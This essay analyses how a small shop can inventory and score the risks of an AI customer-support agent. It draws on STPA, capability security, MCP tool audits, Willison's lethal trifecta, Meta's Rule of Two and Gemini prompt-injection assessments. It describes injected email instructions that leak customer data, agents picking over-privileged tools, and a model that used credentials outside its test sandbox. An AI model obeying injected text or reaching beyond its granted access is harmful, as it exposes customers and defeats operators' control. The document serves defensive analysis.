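Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and has tools to list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though nobody has attacked it and each tool has worked.

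The analysis starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice of changes. These values lead to two requirements. The agent must leave private information out of emails unless the user authorises it, and it must promptly notify everyone invited of every change. An analyst who looked only for leaks might have taken away the agent's permission to send mail, and people would then have turned up at the wrong time.

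Doshi and colleagues turned the requirements into rules that a program outside the agent could enforce. They tested a formal model of the design with software that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found a leak when the model lacked the rules but found no violation once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the program for working agents. The rules also need labels that mark data as private, and tool servers don't reliably supply them, so an organization adopting the design would have to label its own data or press its suppliers to do so.

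People with the authority to stop an agent may act too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent at a fictional AI company based on real companies' public documents. One unsafe action they identified was ordering the agent to stop only after it had done harm, either because the warning sat in a queue or because the company's procedure took too long. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also singles out timing, because AI systems can act much faster than the people in charge of them. At the shop, the employee who has full authority to stop the agent checks refunds only once a week. Even with a limit of €500 a day, the shop could lose €3,500 between checks.

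STPA examines controls as designed, so Carlucci and colleagues added a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how good controls weaken over time. They describe how permission exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same as the work grows. Each change is reasonable, but all of them weaken control. They also expect that even careful reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code will check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently. The employee who approves large claims from the agent's notes faces the same risk.

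Other applications place much of the danger outside the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI research agent and finds human, organisational and technical causes of possible losses, though it doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. A case study of an AI decision-support system, presented at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), identified outputs that bypass validation and interfaces that erode the operator's trust. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), from SEI, the institute that developed OCTAVE, criticises red teams for attacking the generative model alone and for not connecting their findings to real-world harm. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that safety work should shift from the individual agent to the system around it.

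This evidence establishes that the method produces plausible scenarios for agents, but not how often those scenarios happen. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards by severity or likelihood because they had no data from inside a company. They also say that different analysts would probably have produced different sets of hazards.

### The price of a model

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has taken much less time and money than older methods of hazard analysis. But those methods include fault trees and other laborious techniques, and a small shop would be comparing STPA with a one-page inventory. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that cost holds the method back, not doubt about its value. Falzone and Treynor Sloss estimate that an analysis at Google takes some weeks of engineers' work. According to Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months on Google's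 pilot study and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, but few shops employ such a person.

Language models can do some of the work of STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the method's extensive paperwork. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios, but warned that this can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses that concern by applying STPA to its own AI analysis tool, and derives 29 rules for the tool and the system around it.

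The method can also miss data leaks when applied to agents. Fetching a web page looks like feedback, so an analyst may ask only whether the page arrives late or contains false information, and forget that the request can carry a customer's address out of the shop. The list of permissions and the data flow diagram make this risk easier to notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to look at risk both component by component and across the whole system.

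A shop doesn't have to analyse everything. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses adapting pure STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Leveson and Thomas allow an analyst to start with an incomplete model, provided it has one controller, one control action and one controlled process. The shop could start with the agent, the refund command and the payment provider, then add outgoing mail the following week.

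## Can the inventory be complete?

The shop can check its list of the agent's six permissions against its access rules and make the list complete and accurate. But the list would still leave out what the agent can reach through those permissions, such as the warehouse worker who trusts the support address, or a password on a wiki page.

### Permission and authority

In *Robust Composition*, a thesis on secure programming, Miller (2006) uses "permission" only for what a program may do to things it can access directly. "Authority" covers every effect the program can cause, including effects through other programs, so it corresponds to an agent's reach. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file. Bob may not, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file without permission to touch it.

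At the shop, strangers are in Bob's position. No access rule lets a customer issue a refund, but anyone may write to an agent that can. Karp (2026) gave a simpler example in an online discussion of permission and authority. If someone has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, the caller has the authority to make that update.

The distinction complicates the standard advice to give a program the least privilege it needs, which Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Miller points out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority. Read-only access to the wiki looks ideal if the shop wants to minimize permission, but to minimize authority, somebody has to read the wiki before granting access.

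Working out authority exactly is usually impractical, since it depends on how every program along the way will behave. Miller's solution is to overestimate it by assuming that each program will do anything its permissions allow, and following the connections from there. If Bob can't affect the file even on that assumption, he can't affect it at all. If he can, he may or may not be able to affect it in practice, as Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained*. Too large an overestimate would lead the shop to reject harmless arrangements, so the analyst may tighten it by accounting for programs that reliably limit what others can do.

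The payment system is such a program because it always enforces the €200 cap, but the model isn't, so the analyst has to assume it will do anything its tools allow.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use. To let it save them, Tymshare had given it permission to write any file in the compiler's home directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it, so Tymshare lost the billing information.

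The compiler acted on the user's request with the company's permission. It had no way to specify which of its two sources of permission to use for each file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users legitimately want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of permission, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to have the user give the compiler an unforgeable reference to a file instead of its name. The reference both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a user who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to give.

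The support agent is also a deputy. When a stranger's email names another customer, the agent uses the shop's permission to look her up, because the database tool accepts any name. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the alternative by comparing two Unix commands for copying a file. `cp` receives the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command line opens the two files and passes only those to the command. The shop could do the same by having its software attach the sender's order to each email, and the agent would then need no access to the customer database.

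Hardy's story also shows how a correct inventory can become misleading. The compiler's code was sound until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the home directory. To notice the danger, somebody would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. If the shop gives its agent a seventh permission, the analyst can't simply add a row, because the new permission may change what the agent can do with the other six.

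### Computing reach

An analyst can work out an agent's reach in four steps:

1. List the agent's identities and credentials, including any that tool servers hold on its behalf.
2. List what each one allows.
3. Add whatever those assets contain or trigger, such as a password on a page or a person who acts on a message.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for everything new, until a pass adds nothing.

In symbols, let R₀ be the agent's credentials and permissions. Each pass then gives:

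Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {everything that the items in Rₙ contain, unlock or trigger}

The analyst stops when a round adds nothing new to the inventory (Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ). With a fixed list of assets, this has to happen eventually, because the analyst never removes items from the inventory. Some effects need two items together, such as a token and a tool that can send it, so the analyst should check each new item in combination with the whole inventory.

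Suppose an engineer at the shop once wrote a wiki page on restoring the customer database. The page includes an administrator token for the database host, the company on whose servers the database runs. The passes would go like this:

| Pass | What the analyst examines | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent's service account, its tokens, and the password that the database tool holds | The six permissions |
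| 1 | What the six permissions lead to | The administrator token on the wiki page; the warehouse worker who sends replacements when the support address asks; the employee who pays large claims |
| 2 | What the token allows and what the two people can do | Deleting the customer database; deleting its backups, which the host keeps under the same account; opening any other database there; creating more tokens; sending out stock; paying claims above €200 |
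| 3 | What those assets contain or trigger | Staff records, in a second database; the website's checkout, which fails without the customer database |
| 4 | The staff records and the checkout | Nothing |

Permission to read the wiki leads to the loss of the database and its backups, although it looked like the safest of the six permissions. As with the machines on Lambert's graph, the danger of a permission depends on what the agent can reach through it.

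The agent also needs a way to use the token. It has permission to fetch any web page, and some tools for fetching pages can also send any other web request the model composes. With such a tool, the agent could delete the database itself, because the host accepts administrators' commands as web requests. If the tool can only retrieve pages, the agent could still copy the token into a reply, and whoever received it could delete the database.

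The shop should remove the token from the page and have the host cancel it, because copies may survive in the wiki's page history or the agent's saved summaries. When the analyst repeats the procedure, the database, backups and staff records no longer appear in the table. Moving the backups to a different company would protect only the backups.

Deciding what an asset contains is easier than deciding what it triggers. The agent can email anyone, and almost anyone might do something because of an email, so an analyst who counted every such effect would never finish. It's reasonable to include only employees who act on the agent's messages and customers who trust the support address, but the inventory should record this choice.

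The inventory will be too large if the agent would never open the page with the token, and too small if the analyst has overlooked something. Software can search a wiki for text that looks like a token, but it will probably miss a sentence saying that the password is the founder's birthday.

### What no algorithm can decide

A larger company would want software to do this work, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right could leak.

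They represent a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, and each cell contains the subject's rights over that object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a fixed series of operations that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Before checking for leaks, the analyst removes the subjects that the owner trusts, because otherwise an owner's ability to share a file would count as a leak.

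The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a strip of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that moves along the strip and changes symbols according to its current state. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell as a subject, and its symbol as a right that the subject has over itself. The subject at the head's position also has a right that stands for the machine's state. Each kind of move has its own command, and when the head passes the end of the strip, a command creates a new subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary system is safe.

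This construction needs commands that combine several operations, and it needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without either, the question becomes decidable, though not necessarily easy:

| Rules for changing permissions | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Commands may combine operations and create subjects | No |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes, but probably in exponential time if the algorithm has to accept any set of commands |
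| Commands can't create anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in linear time |

In exponential time, each addition to the system can multiply the work, while in linear time a system twice as large takes about twice as long to analyze. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the proof behind the second row, but the theorem in the first row still holds.

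The last row comes from a model that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, describes it as a diagram in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Only four rules can change the diagram:

- *take*: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y has;
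- *grant*: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has;
- *create*: x can create something new and have any rights over it;
- *remove*: x can give up rights over y.

Unlimited creation does no harm here, because a new item gives its creator no new rights over anything older. Someone can obtain a right over y only if somebody already has that right and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. Rights can travel in either direction between users or programs that such arrows link directly, if everyone cooperates, but they can travel through passive objects such as files only along certain patterns of arrows. An algorithm can check these conditions by searching the original diagram, in time proportional to the diagram's size.

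The two results don't conflict, because they concern different rules. Harrison and colleagues cover almost any rules a designer might invent, while the take-grant model has only four fixed rules and assumes that everyone who could help pass on a right will do so. Harrison and colleagues also warn against reading too much into their theorem, which doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Miller says people often misread it as showing that the calculation is never possible.

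The shop has one small system, and its agent can't change any access rule, so the theorem hardly affects it at first. However, anyone who has the administrator token can create more tokens. The analyst can cover these by writing "everything on this host", without predicting which tokens somebody might create. This takes a minute, though it may overestimate the agent's reach. An agent that could rewrite its company's access rules would be harder to analyse, which is a good reason not to build one.

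A fast algorithm also can't correct a wrong diagram. Bishop has separate rules for passing on rights and passing on information, but notes that a reference of the kind Hardy wanted is both a right and information, since anyone who knows it can use it. The token on the wiki page works the same way. If the analyst labels the arrow from the agent to the wiki "read", the algorithm will report that the agent can't obtain administrator rights, which follows from the diagram but isn't true of the shop. The label should be "take", but only someone who has seen the page would know that. The thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* proposed three extensions to the model and used them to find weaknesses in an existing computer system.

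### Changes after deployment

Even a correct calculation goes out of date, and a list of an agent's tools may be wrong within a day. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent can gain options while it runs by loading packaged instructions, writing a tool for itself, starting a subordinate process, connecting to a remote service or restoring a saved copy of itself.

Zhang's design separates the actions an agent can request from the effects it is allowed to have. A new tool expands what the agent can request without expanding what it may affect, because every action still has to pass a check at the point where it would touch a file or an outside service. A subordinate process can't receive more authority than the process that started it. In Zhang's tests, the system blocked all 119 unauthorised effects and allowed all 119 legitimate ones. On such a system, the shop could list the permissions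 behind the checks and ignore how many tools the agent had written. The protection is limited because an MCP server on the same machine may run with all the rights of the account that started it.

The same approach works for any agent that can run code. A list of the programs it has written so far is little use, because it can write another one. The inventory should record what the account that runs the programs can do.

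Agents increasingly have open-ended tools of this kind. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. A browser is one row in an inventory, but what an agent can do with it depends on every website where the browser is logged in. Stein also found that AI helped write 62% of new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so it may be hard to find a person who knows exactly what a new tool does.

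An inventory of permissions can also miss delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, argues that least privilege has to cover five things: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs them, what the agent asks them to do, how much data they return, and how much authority a subordinate agent receives. The shop's six permissions cover the first and part of the third. They don't show that the database tool returns a customer's whole record when the agent needs only an order number.

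Suppose the shop adds a second agent that reads the first one's notes and orders spare parts. Each agent's inventory could be correct without showing that a stranger's email can now lead to an order for 500 lampshades. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem, in which several agents' permissions combine across departments. It proposes analysing the permissions before deployment to find combinations that need human approval or tighter limits. The shop's analyst can do something similar by starting the reach procedure with both agents' permissions in one list.

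### Tools that do more than they declare

Employees usually fill in an inventory from a tool's description, and the description may be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. The two didn't match for 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

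Their program prompts a language model to check whether the description and the code agree, then prompts it to look for disagreements. If the two answers conflict, the program uses another prompt to settle the matter. On a test set of 400 real tools, it found 192 of 197 confirmed mismatches, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were real. An existing security scanner for MCP tools flagged only 50 of the 197.

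Not all of these mismatches widen an agent's reach. The most common type, at 35.4%, is a tool that does less than its description promises. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, which comes to about 470 tools, or one in 40 of all those in the study. Some other tools had extra functions that their descriptions left out. The cases that Shi and colleagues describe include:

- a tool for converting PDF files "locally" that uploads them to an outside service;
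- a trading tool that promises to ask for the user's approval and then places the order without asking;
- a tool for running "safe" database queries that runs any command and saves the changes;
- a tool for repeating a message that adds a secret key to its reply.

The PDF converter would matter most to the shop. An inventory based on its description would list "read attachments, no outside recipients", even while the converter sent customers' invoices to a company nobody had heard of. This mismatch doesn't require an attacker, since a developer may change the code and forget to update the description.

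The shop can observe what a tool does instead of relying on its description. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present a program that searches a server's code for risky functions and then runs the server in an isolated environment to monitor its behaviour. The program will probably find many risky functions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined 2,562 MCP applications and found that 56% used network functions and 48% used system resources. These figures show how many tools could send data out, but not how many have more access than they need, since a tool that fetches web pages needs the network. Li and colleagues warn that any of these applications can inherit broad system privileges with little isolation.

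### Unused permissions and unknown agents

An inventory built from a month's log of an agent's actions would leave out most of the agent's permissions. For the shop's agent, the log would include the wiki pages it read about delivery times but not the page with the token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those figures are for ordinary software, but agents often run under the same kinds of account.

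Agents may also use more privilege than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have sufficed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found the same behaviour in a wide range of models using simulated tools. In some cases, an agent switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. Additional training reduced the behaviour considerably. An analyst therefore shouldn't leave a powerful permission out of the inventory just because the agent has no reason to use it.

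Some permissions can be used to obtain others. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studied serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines without a server of their own, and found that 18.8% had unneeded permissions that could let an intruder gain further privileges. The inventory row for such a permission has to include whatever it can be used to obtain. The study also found far less excess privilege in applications with a separate policy for each function than in those with one policy for everything, which supports giving each agent its own service account. A policy can become too broad even if nobody at the company changes it, because cloud providers keep dividing their services into finer permissions.

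An inventory can also omit an entire agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey that the vendor Token Security commissioned, reports that 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown AI agents within the past year, yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half were highly confident even though they had recently discovered agents they didn't know about. The vendor has an interest in alarming results, but the finding is believable because an employee can connect an agent to a work mailbox in minutes.

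Models have also used credentials that nobody gave them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. An inventory that lists only the credentials an agent is supposed to have would miss these, so the reach procedure includes any credential the agent can find.

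### Working with an incomplete inventory

An incomplete inventory is still reliable in one direction. If its entries are correct, everything on it is within the agent's reach:

what the analyst has found ⊆ the agent's reach ⊆ Miller's overestimate

The shop can therefore use its inventory to show that the agent can delete the database, but not that it can't read the payroll. Only the overestimate can justify saying that the agent can't do something, and only if it is based on an accurate description of the system.

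The shop can start removing access before the inventory is complete. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a design that works out an agent's permissions from the text of each task and supplies only the credentials the task requires. It argues that a credential the agent never receives can't be misused, however capable the agent becomes. That is true only if the agent can't reach another copy. Nobody gave the support agent the administrator token, but the agent could read it anyway. Cancelling the token makes every copy useless, even if the analyst hasn't found every page that contains it.

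The shop can also make omissions less dangerous by refusing whatever isn't on the list, as the five countries' cyber agencies advise for unregistered agents and keys. If the fetch tool opens only the websites of the courier and a few manufacturers, the agent itself can't use a forgotten token for some other service. It could still send the token to a stranger in a reply, so the database host should also accept administrator commands only from the shop's own network. The shop can set both limits without knowing that the token exists.

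Finally, employees can compare the logs with the inventory. A request to the database host would stand out because no row lists such a request, and somebody could investigate before the next one. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 11% of respondents automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope. The shop could begin by blocking any credential or website that isn't in the inventory, and adding a row whenever a legitimate request fails.

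## Is an inventory enough to estimate risk?

The shop's inventory shows that the agent can issue refunds and, until somebody cancels the administrator token on the wiki, can also cause the loss of the customer database. From the inventory, the analyst can work out much of the maximum cost of each event. But an inventory doesn't record how likely an event is, so the analyst can't yet tell which risk is bigger.

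### Two losses in euros

Suppose the payment provider accepts at most 50 refunds a day from the agent's account, and the employee who used to check refunds once a week now checks them every evening. With these invented figures, the most that refund abuse could cost before she notices is:

€200 × 50 refunds a day × 1 day = €10,000

The first two factors belong in the inventory because the payment provider enforces them. If 50 were only the number of refunds on the busiest day so far, an attacker could exceed it, and the calculated loss would not be a maximum. The third factor depends on how often the employee checks. With weekly checks, the same permissions could have cost €70,000.

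No access rule contains the value of the database, so somebody has to estimate it. Suppose the owner puts the cost of lost orders, compensation and rebuilding the records at €2 million. Multiplying each maximum by a yearly chance gives the expected loss:

| Event | Maximum loss | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund abuse | €10,000 | 30% | €3,000 |
| Database deleted, low guess | €2 million | 0.1% | €2,000 |
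| Database deleted, middle guess | €2 million | 1% | €20,000 |
| Database deleted, high guess | €2 million | 10% | €200,000 |

On the middle guess, the expected loss from losing the database is almost seven times that from refund abuse. But the shop has no experience of agents deleting databases, and a sensible person could defend any figure from 0.1% to 10%. Below 0.15%, refund abuse is the bigger risk, so the analyst would have to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from a chance of one in 500, and the inventory doesn't help with that. Expected loss also treats a 0.15% chance of losing €2 million as equal to a 30% chance of losing €10,000, although only the larger loss would close the shop.

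Fortunately, the shop can decide what to do without settling the order. A limit on the agent pays for itself within a year if:

yearly chance × reduction in loss > yearly cost of the limit

Cancelling the token takes an engineer an hour, at a cost of about €60, and could prevent a loss of €2 million. It is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.003%, and even the low guess is far higher. The agent never needed the token for its job, so nobody loses anything. Cancelling it closes that route to the database however likely an attack is, though an intruder could still steal an administrator's password.

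Refunds are different because the agent's job requires it to pay them. If the shop lowered the cap to €100, the maximum loss would fall by €5,000, but employees would have to handle perhaps 500 more claims a year at €4 each, for a total of €2,000. The lower cap is worth that cost only if the yearly chance of abuse is above 40%. Likelihood therefore matters most for the permissions that the job needs, because limiting those costs money.

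### The attack surface metric

Security researchers scored software by what it exposes long before anyone deployed AI agents. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines the attack surface as the resources an adversary can use to send data into a system or get data out of it. The paper sorts these into methods (code that receives or sends data), channels (connections such as network sockets) and untrusted data items (such as files that outsiders can also change).

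Simply counting the resources would be misleading, because a method that runs with an administrator's privileges is more useful to an attacker than one that doesn't. Each resource therefore gets a ratio:

der = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential comes from a method's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must first acquire. The analyst assigns numbers to these and adds up the ratios, so that a system with methods M, channels C and data items I has three scores:

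attack surface = ⟨ Σ der(m) for m in M, Σ der(c) for c in C, Σ der(d) for d in I ⟩

The ratio partly substitutes for likelihood, on the assumption that attackers tend to choose whatever does the most damage for the least effort. Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. To check their approach, they surveyed 20 expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. Their scores are too low because they had no tool that could trace data from one method to the next.

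A simplified version for the support agent needs only the places where outsiders' text can enter. Everything the agent reads joins the same input, so each place has the same damage potential. The values here, again invented, are 6 while the token is on the wiki and 3 after the shop cancels it.

| Where the text enters | Effort | Score with the token | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 6 | 3 |
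| Web page that the agent fetches | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wiki page, if an employee pastes the text in | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 11 | 5.5 |

Cancelling the token halves the score. It is fair to use the score to compare two versions of one agent in this way, which is the sort of use Manadhata and colleagues intended. But they estimate technical damage, such as gaining an administrator's privileges, and leave out monetary loss, so a halved score doesn't mean that the expected loss has halved.

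The metric also measures the wrong kind of effort for an agent. Anyone can email the shop, so an attacker only has to find wording that the model follows, and access rights don't affect how hard that is. If the shop switched to a model that was ten times easier to fool, the shop's score would still be 5.5.

### Grading actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want people to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, the deletion of critical records and traffic leaving the network. Every reply to a customer leaves the shop's network, so the shop would have to interpret the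 last example loosely.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies rank agents by what they can affect, which actions they can complete alone and how hard those actions are to undo. This ranking doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

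A company with 40 agents could produce such a ranking from its inventories in a few days if the inventories record which limits other systems enforce. For the support agent, the analyst would write "€10,000 in refunds" and "a customer's home address disclosed to a stranger". The shop might recover some of the money but can't undo the disclosure, which is a good reason to work on preventing the disclosure first, even though nobody knows how often either would happen.

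The accuracy of the grade depends on what the analyst counts as an effect. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. The support agent could make a similar unauthorised commitment by promising a customer a new €600 table in an email. The payment system would record no refund, but the shop would have to honour the promise or dispute it.

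### The lethal trifecta

Scores for single actions can hide a dangerous combination. OpenAI tells companies to test capabilities together, and gives the example of access to sensitive data paired with the ability to send messages outside. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already turned this into a simple rule. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

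- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally.

The hidden instruction to email a customer's home address to a stranger relies on all three. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. An analyst can apply the rule by adding three columns to the inventory:

| Permission | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
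|---|---|---|---|
| Read the support mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Read the customer database | Yes | In fields that customers fill in | No |
| Issue refunds | No | No | No |
| Read the wiki | Yes | If it contains text from outside | No |
| Fetch any web page | No | Yes | Yes |

Several combinations of the agent's access complete the trifecta. Reading the mailbox and sending mail are enough alone, because the mailbox contains other customers' letters as well as the attacker's. If the shop removed only the agent's access to the customer database, the agent could still forward the other customers' letters.

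According to Willison, suppliers have fixed most reported cases by blocking the channel that could send data out. The shop can do this for the fetch tool with a short list of allowed websites. It can't do this for mail, because the stranger who sends the hostile message is the person the agent is supposed to answer. Letting the agent reply only to the sender would deliver the data to the attacker. The shop has to restrict the agent's access to private data instead, in both the mailbox and the database.

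Willison distrusts products that claim to block 95% of attacks, and calls that figure "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A false refund doesn't require any private data to leave the shop, so the trifecta doesn't cover it. Willison concedes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his rule deals only with data theft, and he welcomes a broader one from Meta. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

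- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

A session here means one run with a fresh input, so nothing the agent read earlier carries over. An agent that needs all three properties at once needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The support agent has all three, and each way of dropping one has a cost:

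| Property the shop gives up | What remains | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | Answering people whom the shop already trusts | Strangers get no answer, and answering them is the agent's job |
| [B] | General questions, for example about delivery times | The agent can't look up an order or pay a refund |
| [C] | Drafts of replies and refunds for an employee to approve | At 120 emails a day and a minute each, two hours of her time |

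The shop could also split the work between two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form with only an order number and a type of complaint from a fixed list. The second would see only the form, check the order and pay the refund. An instruction injected into the email couldn't reach the second session, because the form has no room for a sentence. The split would do little to stop Leo, the refund fraudster, because a false claim that his lamp is broken still fits on the form.

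Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Several of the shop's problems therefore remain: the mix-up between two customers with the same surname, the second refund paid because the provider reports overnight, and the sparking lamp that nobody hears about. Meta also leaves out results of injection that it considers less consequential, such as misinformation in a reply. But a reply that sends a customer to a fake page asking for her bank details is more serious than that.

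Both rules depend on an inventory, because the analyst has to know what the agent can read and where it can send things. They also depend on knowing about prompt injection, because an analyst who had never heard of it would have no reason to mark which permissions bring in strangers' text. Meta intends its rule to apply only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

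Neither rule produces a likelihood. Both give the same result for a model that follows one injected instruction in ten and a model that follows one in 10,000. This is an advantage with the token or an unneeded web tool, because the shop can act without an estimate. But the rules don't help the shop choose between a refund cap of €100 and one of €200.

### From a user's assets to scored risks

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, went all the way from a list of assets to a score for each risk. They assessed Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar, open apps and control devices in the home. Their method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars, and has four steps:

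1. list the user's assets and describe the likely adversaries;
2. list the threats and score the impact and likelihood of each;
3. combine the two scores in a matrix;
4. propose remedies and score the risk that would remain.

The assets are personal data, the applications the assistant controls, devices, and what Nassi and colleagues call the user's mode and mood, which includes where the user is and how they feel. An assistant that reads abuse aloud can harm a person's mood, which few inventories of permissions would mention. Nassi and colleagues then worked through 14 attack scenarios, most of which they demonstrated on their own accounts. Each relies on indirect prompt injection, for instance through an email or a calendar invitation.

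For impact, they rate financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical, and the highest of the four counts. A financial loss below $100 is minor, for example, and one above $10,000 is critical. For likelihood, they average six factors, each from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). A typical attack on Gemini scores as follows:

| Factor | Typical attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
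| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The user's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Four of the 14 risks were rated critical: filming the user, opening the windows of their home, stealing their emails, and a worm that spreads from one user to the next. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. That puts 10 of 14, or 71%, at high or above, while the abstract gives 73%. The authors also describe both spam and disinformation as having a minor effect on the user, yet rate one as a medium risk and the other as low.

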